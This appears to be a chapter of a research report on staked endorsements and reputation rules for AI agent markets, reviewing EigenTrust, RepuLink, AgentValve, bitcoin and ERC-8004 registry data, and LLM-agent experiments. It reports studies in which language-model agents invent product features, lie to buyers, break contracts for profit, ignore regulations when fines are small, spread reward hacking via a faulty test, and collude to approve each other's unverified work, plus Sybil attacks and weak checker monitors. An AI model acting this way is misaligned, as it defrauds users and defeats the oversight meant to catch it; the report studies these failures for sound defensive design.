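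The garment factories suggest a way to back a cleaner without locking up a bond. If the retailer already buys other services from the sponsor, it can deduct the cost of a failure from its next payment. The deduction can't exceed what the retailer owes the sponsor, and the sponsor needs some way to recover the money from the cleaner's owner. In Dhaka, referrers often lived in the same compound as the workers they had referred.

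## Tests of endorsement rules on network data

A registry that holds thousands of endorsements needs a rule for turning them into a decision about one agent. Computer scientists have designed many such rules and tested them on records of ratings and payments. These tests can measure how well a rule sorts agents whose conduct is already known, but not how sponsors would respond to the rule, because the people in the records were never subject to it.

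### Trust that only moves forward

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where some users supplied fake files. Each user rates another by subtracting bad downloads from good ones, and a negative total counts as zero. The algorithm divides each user's ratings by their sum, so everyone has the same amount of trust to give out. It then weights that trust by the giver's own score. If *c*ᵢⱼ is the share of its trust that user *i* gives to user *j*, the scores *t* satisfy

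*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *ap*ⱼ.

The last term reserves a fraction *a* of all trust for a few pre-trusted users, such as the network's founders. In simulations, EigenTrust sharply reduced bad downloads even when up to 70 per cent of users belonged to a malicious group.

Trust in this formula moves only from the user who gives a rating to the user who receives it. Suppose a sponsor endorses the data cleaner and the cleaner steals the customer list. The retailer's bad rating lowers the cleaner's score but not the sponsor's, which depends on how others rate the sponsor. Kamvar and colleagues assume that users who supply good files also give honest ratings. A sponsor that does its own work well but sells its endorsements would break that assumption without lowering its score.

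Forward propagation also favours groups that endorse one another. Suppose honest users give 5 per cent of their trust to a fraudster, *a* is 0.1, and all the pre-trusted users are honest. If the fraudster passed its trust on to honest users, it would hold about 4 per cent of all trust. If it instead created extra identities, and the whole group endorsed only its own members, the group would hold about 31 per cent. This is a Sybil attack, and *Web3Recommend* (2023) concludes that EigenTrust does not resist it. In experiments with a related rule, *Flow-based reputation* (2012) found that adding pre-trusted users made such attacks less effective. Reid and colleagues point out that the invented endorsers can also outweigh a customer's genuine warning.

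### Charging the sponsor

*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) proposes a rule called RepuLink that keeps endorsements separate from ratings of completed work. This separation lets RepuLink trace who endorsed an agent when that agent gets a bad rating.

Let *T*ᵢⱼ be the share of agent *i*'s favourable ratings that goes to agent *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ the share of *i*'s endorsements that goes to *j*. The new reputation of *j* is

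*R*ⱼ = α Σᵢ *T*ᵢⱼ*R*ᵢ + (1 − α) Σᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ*R*ᵢ,

where α is the weight on ratings and the reputations on the right are those from the previous round. A newcomer has no ratings, so its starting reputation comes entirely from its sponsors. After each round, RepuLink sets negative reputations to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

The penalty for sponsors starts with a signal for each agent, *s*ⱼ = 1 − exp(−β*N*ⱼ), where *N*ⱼ is the total negative feedback the agent has received and β sets how strongly the signal reacts. The signal is 0 for an agent without complaints and approaches 1 as complaints accumulate. RepuLink then passes it back along the endorsements:

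π = γ*Es* + γ²*E*²*s* + γ³*E*³*s* + …

The first term is the penalty for direct sponsors, the second is the penalty for their sponsors, and so on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes the penalty smaller at each step.

Suppose A endorses only B, and B endorses only C. A and B have no complaints, but C has enough for β*N* to equal 1, so its signal is 0.63. With γ = 0.5, B's penalty is 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.32, and A's is 0.25 × 0.63, or about 0.16. This penalty doesn't apply to C, but C's bad ratings reduce its reputation directly. A matching series rewards sponsors for their endorsees' positive feedback.

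It is less clear that B ends up with a lower reputation. The published algorithm applies the penalties first, then calculates B's new reputation from the agents that rate or endorse B. B's own deduction therefore lowers the reputation of C and anyone else B has rated or endorsed, while A's smaller deduction affects B. Elsewhere the paper describes applying the penalties as a final step, which would lower B's reputation as intended.

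The penalty is also much larger than a typical reputation. Reputations add up to 1, so in a network of 5,881 agents the average is about 0.00017. Unless rewards offset it, a deduction of 0.32 would reduce almost any sponsor's reputation to zero after a single bad endorsement. To work as a graduated penalty, the deduction would have to be scaled to the reputations in the network.

### Many endorsements and offsetting rewards

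An agent that endorses many others is penalized less for each bad one, because RepuLink divides the weight of the agent's endorsements among them. If B endorsed ten agents equally and only C was bad, B's penalty would fall from 0.32 to about 0.03, and with a hundred endorsees it would be about 0.003. If all the endorsees were as bad as C, the penalty would be 0.32 again.

This makes some sense, since each of the ten endorsees also receives only a tenth of B's support. But a relying party may check only whether a reputable sponsor has endorsed the cleaner, not how many others the sponsor has endorsed. The sponsor could then take bribes from ten bad cleaners and risk no more than it would for one, as with a bond shared among many endorsements.

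Rewards can cancel penalties too. If *P* is an agent's total positive feedback, the reward signal is 1 − exp(−λ*P*), where λ plays the same role as β. The reward minus the penalty for a direct sponsor is then

γ*E*ᵢⱼ × [exp(−β*N*ⱼ) − exp(−λ*P*ⱼ)].

The sponsor gains whenever λ*P* is larger than β*N*. Each rating runs from −10 to 10. Suppose β and λ are both 0.1, and the cleaner has one rating of −10 for stealing a customer list and two of +10 for small jobs. The term in brackets is 0.37 − 0.14, or about 0.23, so a sponsor that endorses only this cleaner gains about 0.12. The theft may have cost far more than the two jobs were worth, but the rating scale can't reflect that. The cleaner's owner could also post the two good ratings under other identities.

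RepuLink also reduces a sponsor's recorded confidence in an agent that gets bad ratings. B's confidence in C would fall from 1 to 0.37, but because C is B's only endorsee, dividing by the total brings the weight back to almost exactly 1. If B had other endorsees, weight would shift to them and B's later penalties for C would shrink. Wu and Konstantinidis acknowledge that automatic withdrawal would eventually eliminate the penalty, so they held endorsements fixed when simulating how reputations change over time.

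That simulation had seven invented agents and 30 rounds. Three of the agents had the same 60 per cent chance of satisfying a customer and differed only in whom they endorsed. On the paper's display scale, the reputation of the one that endorsed a good agent rose to about 0.87, and the reputation of the one that endorsed a bad agent fell to about 0.60. The bad agent's sponsor did lose reputation here, so the software may apply penalties as a final step.

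### RepuLink on trading data

The main tests used ratings from two marketplaces where people traded bitcoin. Bitcoin OTC has 5,881 users and 35,592 ratings, 89 per cent of them positive, and Bitcoin Alpha has 3,783 users and 24,186 ratings, 93 per cent of them positive. Neither marketplace records endorsements, so Wu and Konstantinidis used data from Epinions, a product-review site where users list the reviewers they trust. They matched users across the sites and treated each trust link as an endorsement. But someone who trusts a person's product reviews has not vouched for that person as a bitcoin trader, so the data contain no real sponsors.

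The comparison covered EigenTrust and four other rules, PageRank, PowerTrust, AbsoluteTrust and ShapleyTrust. The researchers labelled the top fifth of users as having a high reputation and the bottom fifth as having a low one. They then used four measures:

- AUC is the chance that a rule ranks a random high-reputation user above a random low-reputation user, so guessing scores 0.5.
- Precision is the share of users at the top of the list who have a high reputation.
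- Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation measure how closely the whole ranking agrees with the correct one.

| Measure | RepuLink, OTC | Best rival, OTC | RepuLink, Alpha | Best rival, Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ratings only | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| AUC, ratings and endorsements | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
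| Spearman's correlation | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The last three rows also use both ratings and endorsements. RepuLink leads on every measure, but the first row suggests that sponsor penalties are not the reason. That test used only ratings, so there were no endorsements through which penalties could spread, yet RepuLink's lead in AUC was at least as large. When the researchers varied α with the labels held fixed, RepuLink did better the more weight it put on ratings. On Bitcoin OTC, its AUC rose from 0.74 with a ratings weight of 0.1 to 0.81 with a weight of 0.9.

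The labels are also a weakness because, for the full model, the researchers built them by averaging each user's rating-based score with the number of endorsements the user had received. A rule could therefore do well by reproducing a summary of its own input. It would have been much better to test the rules against an independent record of who later cheated.

The ablation study removed penalties, rewards or both from RepuLink and compared the resulting rankings. Penalties, which hold sponsors accountable, had less effect than rewards. They moved a small group of users a long way in the ranking but left most roughly where they were. Rewards reordered much of the network, and the full model produced a ranking similar to the one with rewards alone. The comparison does not show whether these changes made the ranking more accurate.

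The endorsements in these tests came from an old dataset or a script, so no sponsor could act strategically by taking a bribe, adding harmless endorsees to dilute a penalty, or returning under a new name. Wu and Konstantinidis leave resistance to attacks for future work. RepuLink keeps the records of agents that leave so that they can't clear them by rejoining, but somebody still has to recognise a returning agent.

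### Capping what honest agents can lose

*AgentValve* uses endorsements to decide whether a payment may go ahead, rather than to rank agents. It argues against relying on public scores, citing measurements from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which examined feedback in registries built on the ERC-8004 standard on three blockchains. More than 98 per cent of the feedback records declared neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The study flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base as likely members of coordinated campaigns. Without those reviewers' feedback, 15.8 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8 per cent on Base would have no feedback left.

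The study flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. Some of these reviewers may be genuine, since a platform that funds its customers' accounts could produce the same pattern. But the scores are so easy to fake that there is no limit to how much a purchasing agent could lose by paying more to better-rated providers.

AgentValve sets that limit with the maximum-flow result, which limits a payment according to the trust links between payer and payee. Suppose the purchasing agent and another honest agent each trust a fraudster for 10 dollars, and the purchasing agent trusts the other honest agent for 4. The purchasing agent can pay the fraudster at most 14 dollars, 10 directly and 4 through the other honest agent. Until that payment settles, the other honest agent can pay the fraudster only 6 dollars, because the pending payment reserves the remaining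 4 dollars of its trust. Together they can have at most 20 dollars at risk.

A thousand extra identities would not raise that total, because every payment to them still has to cross one of the two 10-dollar links. In the same way, Victor's hundred friends could not raise Sara's borrowing limit. The total can grow only if honest agents extend more trust to the group or the fraudster pays the entry fee for more.

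If the purchasing agent reports that the 14-dollar payment went badly, AgentValve destroys the trust that supported it. The purchasing agent then no longer trusts the other honest agent at all, because of that agent's link to the fraudster. Unlike a RepuLink penalty, this loss doesn't shrink when a sponsor has many endorsees. But the other honest agent never agreed to vouch for this job. Its link to the fraudster came from a purchase of its own that it had rated well, perhaps a much simpler one. The purchasing agent also doesn't get its 14 dollars back.

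The bound limits losses at any one moment but not the total over time. If a customer does not report a problem before the deadline, AgentValve treats the outcome as neutral and makes the trust available again, so a fraudster whose customers are slow to notice could take 20 dollars repeatedly.

### Fake identities, costs and refused payments

To test the bound, the researchers built a trust network from Ethereum payments made between January and August 2026. They started with about 491,000 transactions by owners of registered agents and kept 12,527 payments between 1,055 owners. These payments produced 1,628 trust links, with a median value of about 12 dollars at the exchange rate used in the paper. They treated every payment as if the customer had been satisfied, which probably overstates the amount of trust.

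The researchers then attached up to 10,000 fake identities to selected parts of the network. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fake identities under two comparison rules, which added up positive feedback across the market, but did not grow under AgentValve. AgentValve's result follows from its design, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements that design correctly. The attackers followed a script and had no chance to win honest customers' trust first.

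Recording a payment over a single trust link cost between 4 and 21 cents in blockchain fees, about three times as much as an ordinary transfer. One route of eight links would cost roughly 11 to 56 cents, and feedback costs extra. In the Ethereum data, 87 per cent of payments went to someone the payer had paid before, so one link might often be enough. These fees are small next to an 80-dollar customer file but large for the purchases agents typically make, since the median payment in the largest agent marketplace is one cent, according to Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*.

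The cap also blocks honest payments. The researchers tried 100 payments of at most about 12 dollars between owners connected by a chain of trust. AgentValve limits the number of links in a route and the number of routes a payment can be split across to keep fees down.

| Longest route | Routes per payment | Accepted | Refused because of these limits | Refused for lack of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
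| 2 links | 1 | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| 6 links | 4 | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| 10 links | 8 | 50% | 6% | 44% |

AgentValve refused half of the payments in the test, even with the loosest limits. The test included only pairs of owners connected by a chain of trust, which make up fewer than 2 per cent of all ordered pairs, so the refusal rate would be higher across all pairs. A new customer can make its first purchase through a TrustRoot, but only up to the amount of trust that the root extends to the provider.

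AgentValve would accept more payments in a denser market. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, it accepted every test payment when it allowed ten links and eight routes. Heavy demand for the same few providers could still cause refusals, since pending payments tie up trust. In a simulation with 1,600 requests per block and out-of-date route information, AgentValve accepted only 37 per cent of payments to these providers, even when customers retried with a new route.

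The present network is also fragile. Removing its most important link cut off 12 per cent of the pairs that could reach each other, while removing a random link cut off 0.3 per cent on average. A malicious buyer with access to the right route could use bad feedback to destroy important links. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could easily gain that access.

### Predicting real purchases

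*Anduin* is a better test of whether trust links contain useful information, because it compares ratings with what buyers did later. It covers 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days in 2026 through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The ratings count payments as implicit endorsements and are based on chains that link a buyer to a provider it already uses, then to another customer of that provider, and finally to a provider the buyer has never tried.

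Suppose the purchasing agent has spent 10 dollars with a translation service. Another customer has spent 4 dollars there and 6 dollars with an unknown cleaner. In the strictest of the three ratings, the cleaner scores 4, the smallest amount on the chain. A fraudster can invent the other customer and its payments to the cleaner for little more than transaction fees, but would have to actually spend the 4 dollars, because that money goes to the translation service.

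Ramji and colleagues hid all payments after a cutoff date and checked whether the ratings predicted the next new provider each buyer paid. One of the two less strict ratings ranked that provider first for 23.6 per cent of buyers, compared with 3.7 per cent for a ranking by number of customers. The researchers also simulated attackers trying to push a provider up the lists of 813 buyers. On average, manipulating that rating cost 20 per cent of what the targeted buyer had spent, compared with 0.9 per cent for a standard rule that counts shared customers.

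That protection is modest in dollar terms. The average buyer in the dataset spent about $37 over the whole period. If the 813 buyers were typical, an attack on one of them would cost around $7.50, much less than a stolen customer list might be worth. The result also depends on the attacker controlling none of the providers the buyer already uses. And a purchase doesn't show that the provider did good work.

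The simulated attackers could join a buyer's network by making purchases, but the other customers in the data were not responding to the ratings, because they didn't know that their purchases might count as endorsements. If such ratings came into use, a provider could secretly offer to refund customers who paid it. *AgentValve* has the same weakness, since a refund doesn't remove the trust that the payment created.

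## Experiments with language-model agents

A stake restrains a software agent only if the prospect of losing it changes what the agent does. This could happen in three ways. The agent may read about the penalty in its instructions or history and take it into account. Its training may have rewarded it for avoiding losses. Or its principal, who pays for the failure, may correct or replace it, which would work even if the agent were indifferent to money.

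No published experiment appears to test staked endorsement directly, by having one model agent vouch for another and forfeit something if that agent misbehaves. The closest experiments have agents post bonds on their own conduct, fine them, lower their ratings, or ask them to approve each other's work.

### A bond on the seller's own claims

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both buyers and sellers. Sellers chose whether to make a good or a poor product and how to advertise it, and buyers learned the quality only after paying. An honest seller earned $4 on a good product and $1 on a poor one. A seller who advertised a poor product as good earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off.

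In one version of the market, buyers' ratings were the only check on sellers' honesty. In the other, a seller could also put $8 in escrow to back its claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would collect the $8 if it was false. A seller caught lying lost $2 overall.

Over five runs of each version, false sales fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 when sellers could post the bond. Total sales rose, so the share of false ones fell even further, from about 13 to 3 per cent. Sellers' profits rose by about a third and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Buyers do not have to challenge every claim for the bond to work. If they challenge a fraction *q* of false claims, a seller earns 6 − 8*q* dollars on average from a lie, which is less than the $4 from honestly selling a good product once *q* exceeds a quarter. But a challenge in this market always revealed the truth, and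 it would be harder to prove that a customer file is badly cleaned.

The size of the effect also depended on the setting. In a second set of runs, Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and planted some about financial pressure. Without the bond, false sales averaged only 7 to 10 per run, so something about these runs reduced deception more than the bond had in the first set. With the bond, false sales fell to 0 when the messages were about higher platform fees and to 1 when they were about debt. When they were about a price war, there were 8.0 false sales with the bond and 9.8 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

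The researchers also asked sellers in the market without bonds about their plans. All indicated that they intended to cheat before leaving, and 63 per cent indicated that they intended to return under a new identity. The questions may have suggested these ideas to them, but the answers fit the theory that reputation is weak where whitewashing is easy.

### Fines that work as prices

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how penalties affect agents that buy on a company's behalf. Twelve models had to choose a printer toner supplier under an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost the company an extra $2,400. The researchers ran each combination of model and conditions 25 times.

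When the instructions stated the rule firmly and did not mention a fine, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 per cent for Gemma 4, while five other models still obeyed every time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini's compliance returned to 100 per cent.

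Gemini's choices make sense if it was weighing the expected fine against the saving. A $2,400 fine can never exceed the $2,400 saving, while a $7,200 fine exceeds it on average if the chance of being caught is above one third. The paper compares this to a study by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a fine for lateness.

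The company would have paid these fines, just as an agent's principal would normally pay for a forfeited bond. A small bond could therefore be worse than none for some models, because the agent would learn from it how little misconduct costs. Publishing cases of slashing might work better than publishing the size of the bond. When the researchers worded the regulation less firmly and kept the fine small, Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed it 8 per cent of the time, but compliance rose to 92 per cent when the model read that another company had been fined. Under the same weak rule, an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9 per cent or less in all twelve models.

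An agent might learn more from an actual loss than from a warning. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents acted as merchants, writing product listings in which they could invent features to attract buyers. Customer complaints lowered a merchant's star rating, which reduced its sales. The study used four models from 2025 or earlier and 30 simulated markets.

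The loss of rating and sales had almost no effect by itself, but a note shown after a merchant's rating fell did. The note reminded the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. When merchants kept this note in memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

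Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because merchants whose ratings never fell did not receive the note and kept inventing features. However, when they showed a version of the note in every round, merchants became honest even if lying carried no penalty. Much of the effect may therefore come from the note rather than the loss. An operator who wants a forfeited bond to influence an agent may have to explain the loss to it afterwards.

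Newer models also break agreements when doing so is profitable. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as suppliers, earned more than a reference agent by breaking contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42 per cent of games. When the other side broke a contract first, the models in the study retaliated in at least 89.5 per cent of games. An agent's threat to stop cooperating with a dishonest sponsor could therefore be believable, as relational stakes require.

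### Do agents act on reputation?

Reputation works as a stake only if other agents act on it. Earlier studies, such as *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) and *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), gave agents information about their partners' past behaviour to see whether this would sustain cooperation. Experiments in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) suggest that agents can recognise a bad partner without making good use of the knowledge. Agents that negotiated repeatedly identified a hidden adversary within a few games, but their results were not significantly better than those of agents without trust scores unless the researchers told them how to use the scores.

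*CoopEval* (2026) compared ways of sustaining cooperation and found that models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. This treatment of newcomers is nearly the opposite of the dues that Friedman and Resnick would impose on them, so an agent that cheated would lose little by changing its name.

Agents may also vouch for members of their own group regardless of merit. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave agents arbitrary group labels and had them share points over ten rounds, in about 4,400 small societies. The label alone produced strong favouritism only when agents gave up nothing by giving points away. When they could keep the points for themselves, they showed favouritism mainly if they had seen members of their group favour one another. On 11 of 15 models, this history increased favouritism by about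 3.5 to 8 points out of 10, and the effect extended to group members the agent had never met. Information about an individual's reputation overrode the effect. A sponsor that has watched its peers endorse one another might therefore endorse a stranger from the same group, unless it can see that stranger's record.

Letting model agents punish each other does not seem to raise their contributions in public-goods games, where each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish others raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of model agents by 0.25 to 2.32. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment.

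In *Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), sanctions from a separate authority reduced collusion more than a written prohibition did. The researchers simulated pairs of firms that chose how much of several goods to produce and could raise their profits by dividing the market between them. They ran each condition 90 times with six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without any rule, and a written prohibition did not reliably reduce it. When software applied published sanctions to evidence of coordination, severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent. This supports having an adjudicator that follows fixed rules, although the firms were sanctioned for their own conduct rather than for a bad endorsement.

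### Buyers who believe what they read

Relying parties that believe unsupported claims may not ask for a stake. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's simulated market of restaurant and customer agents, can test fake credentials, among other tactics, on buyers. Yang and colleagues measured a related weakness by showing model buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. When the dishonest listing contained a single invented feature, Gemma 3 chose it 80 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it at least 95 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 almost always chose it.

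However, agents don't always follow a peer's recommendation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents working in teams could cheat by exploiting a faulty test. After one agent had cheated, 54 of 84 others did too. When the cheater also endorsed the cheat in the team chat, the number was 53, so the endorsement didn't increase cheating beyond the effect of the example. A warning from an honest agent, which named the faulty test and the rule, reduced the number to 18. A registry that collects only endorsements would not record such warnings.

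### Agents that approve each other's work

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied something closer to mutual endorsement. Two agents each checked a computer program for bugs, then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log of checks, but the log never fit within the 200-character message limit. Each agent earned 10 points for a verdict that matched the quality of the work, so accepting usually earned the most points. The agents rejected at first but learned to accept each other's summaries. A few DeepSeek and Gemini pairs openly agreed to do so, and the others gradually began doing so without an explicit agreement.

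Once a pair had accepted each other's unverified work twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and tried different ways of ending the practice. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents still accepted unverified work, based on 15 pairs per model.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
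| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stopped, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect, but the penalty was weak because it only cancelled the reward. An agent that accepted sound work earned 10 points and lost 10, so it ended up with nothing, the same as an agent that rejected the work. A larger penalty might have worked better. The audit message clearly helped with GPT-6-Luna, which again suggests that some agents need to know what a penalty is for.

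Access to the evidence made more difference than the penalty. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work, the agents read the full logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. A sponsor that can't inspect an endorsee's work may get used to vouching for it based on a summary, so a registry could improve endorsements by making the records easy to obtain.

These agents mostly relaxed a rule they could not satisfy. Agents that trade endorsements for profit would be harder to correct. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) models reviewers whose scores decide who gets access to an opportunity. It finds that the reviewers become competitors and that collusion and sabotage reinforce each other. A registry that admitted agents based on peer endorsements would create similar incentives. Sponsors may also fail to recognise a corrupt offer. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in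 Competing LLM Agents* warns that an agent may refuse a tool labelled as unfair but accept the same tool without the label. Tests of sponsors should therefore include bribes that the other party describes as something else.

One countermeasure is to pay colluders to report one another. In *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), every agent posts a deposit for honest service, and the deposits can fund rewards for agents that report collusion. An agent that makes a false report loses a separate deposit. In tests with simulated and physical robots, the system performed about as well as one without collusion. Paying for reports raises the chance of detection, *d*, so a smaller stake may be enough to satisfy *dL* ≥ *b*. The scheme relies on an honest manager to judge the reports.

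### Training and replacement

Most of the evidence that training could make agents sensitive to stakes comes from programs simpler than language models. In *AME* (2026), simulated agents learned from experience whether honesty or cheating paid better. With a stake and audits of 10 per cent of their work, 89 per cent ended up honest. With full slashing and audits of all their work, about 99 per cent did, but the audits cost ten times as much. These agents tracked only two numbers, the payoff from honesty and the payoff from cheating, and language models may learn differently.

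*Social Priors* (2026) shows that training can change how much language models trust others, and that a partner's good record doesn't always undo this change. The study compared "prosocial" and "antisocial" versions of models in a game where players send money to a partner who may return some of it. After ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, the prosocial versions sent about $8.60 whether the partner was described as an ordinary person or as a user of an AI assistant. The antisocial versions sent $7.30 to the ordinary person but only $3.70 to the AI user. The experiment did not involve training models to avoid losing a stake.

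A principal who has lost money can intervene more directly, but Cahyono's results suggest that partial measures often fail. When he replaced one agent in a colluding pair and the rewards continued, the pair was accepting unverified work again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, this happened in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs accepted unverified work every time, even when both agents were new.

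When the rewards stopped, the new agent always followed the rule, but the old one still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Deleting only part of the agents' memory left the practice in place in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part. The owner of a dishonest sponsor might therefore have to wipe its whole memory and remove whatever made false endorsements profitable.

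In these tests the experimenter decided to intervene. None of the studies included an owner who lost a bond and then had to decide whether the agent was worth fixing. Such an owner would also have to notice the loss and trace it to the agent's conduct.

### Five endorsements from one model

Honest sponsors may still make the same mistake. Suppose the purchasing agent is 60 per cent sure that the cleaner is good and needs to be more than 80 per cent sure, as in the first example. Each possible sponsor tests the cleaner, and would endorse 90 per cent of good cleaners but also 30 per cent of bad ones by mistake. One endorsement triples the odds that the cleaner is good, from 1.5 to 4.5, which makes the purchasing agent 82 per cent sure.

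Five independent endorsements multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise confidence to 99.7 per cent. If the sponsors are copies of one model that always reach the same verdict, five endorsements provide no more information than one. For cases in between, suppose the five sponsors share a single verdict some of the time and judge independently the rest of the time. The last column uses the earlier figures of a $20 gain from a clean file and an $80 loss from a bad one.

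| How often the sponsors share one verdict | Confidence after five endorsements | Expected gain from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 99.7% | $19.73 |
| 10% of the time | 96.7% | $16.66 |
| 50% of the time | 88.1% | $8.08 |
| Always | 81.8% | $1.82 |

If the sponsors share a verdict even 10 per cent of the time, a cleaner with all five endorsements is about 12 times as likely to be bad as it would be if their verdicts were fully independent. Five identical sponsors provide no more information than one, but their separate $25 bonds would still provide up to $125 in compensation. An honest mistake could cost the sponsors all five bonds at once.

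Misconduct is also harder to detect when checkers share blind spots. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for agent markets with stakes and slashing, assumes that a model checking another agent's output catches a harmful but correctly formatted result between 33 and 67 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, at least one of three independent checkers catches the result 87.5 per cent of the time, and a stake of about $11.40 deters a $10 bribe. If the three checkers always miss the same faults, they still catch it only 50 per cent of the time, and the stake has to be $20.

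Measurements suggest that different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of tests and 349 on another. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, which were about 22 per cent of all the questions. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so choosing the most capable models as sponsors may make the sponsors less independent.

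Recent results are consistent with this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If each of the 15 had been right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the majority would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. These percentages cannot be used directly in the table above because they come from exam-style questions and mostly measure whether models give the same wrong answer, not how often they overlook the same bad agent.

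The relying party's own model also matters. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a source whose errors resemble the receiver's own does more damage than one that makes random errors equally often, because the receiver is more likely to adopt a wrong answer that it already finds plausible. A purchasing agent would therefore do better with a sponsor built on a different model from its own, if the sponsor is competent. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites research by Song in which reviewers built on a different model could find errors that same-model reviewers missed, but their ability mattered as much as their independence. The purchasing agent can start by asking which model each sponsor uses, but models with different names can still make the same mistakes, as with the Google and Writer models. It could learn more by asking the sponsors to assess cleaners with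 known faults and counting how often they miss the same faults.

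## Observation of agent registries and staking services in use

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where an agent can look up another agent it has never dealt with. The registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two blockchains with lower fees. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the standard, according to Singh (2026).

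If the data cleaner joined, three registries could hold information about it:

- The identity registry gives the cleaner a numbered token that points to a file describing its services.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from other accounts.
- The validation registry is meant to store the results of independent checks on its work.

None of them requires a stake. Registering an agent or rating one costs only a blockchain fee. Stakes could enter through the validation registry, where a validator might put up money and rerun the cleaner's job, but the specification published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals leaves incentives and slashing to whoever runs the validation service. As of 13 May 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no validation registry in operation on the three main networks.

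An earlier version of the specification, also from Ethereum Improvement Proposals, allowed a client to rate an agent only with the agent's signed permission, and only from 0 to 100. The deployed registry accepts almost any number from any account except the agent's owner or operator. Owners can easily avoid this restriction by using a second account. They can also sell an agent's token, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it.

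### What the registries contained in May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating on the three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
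| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

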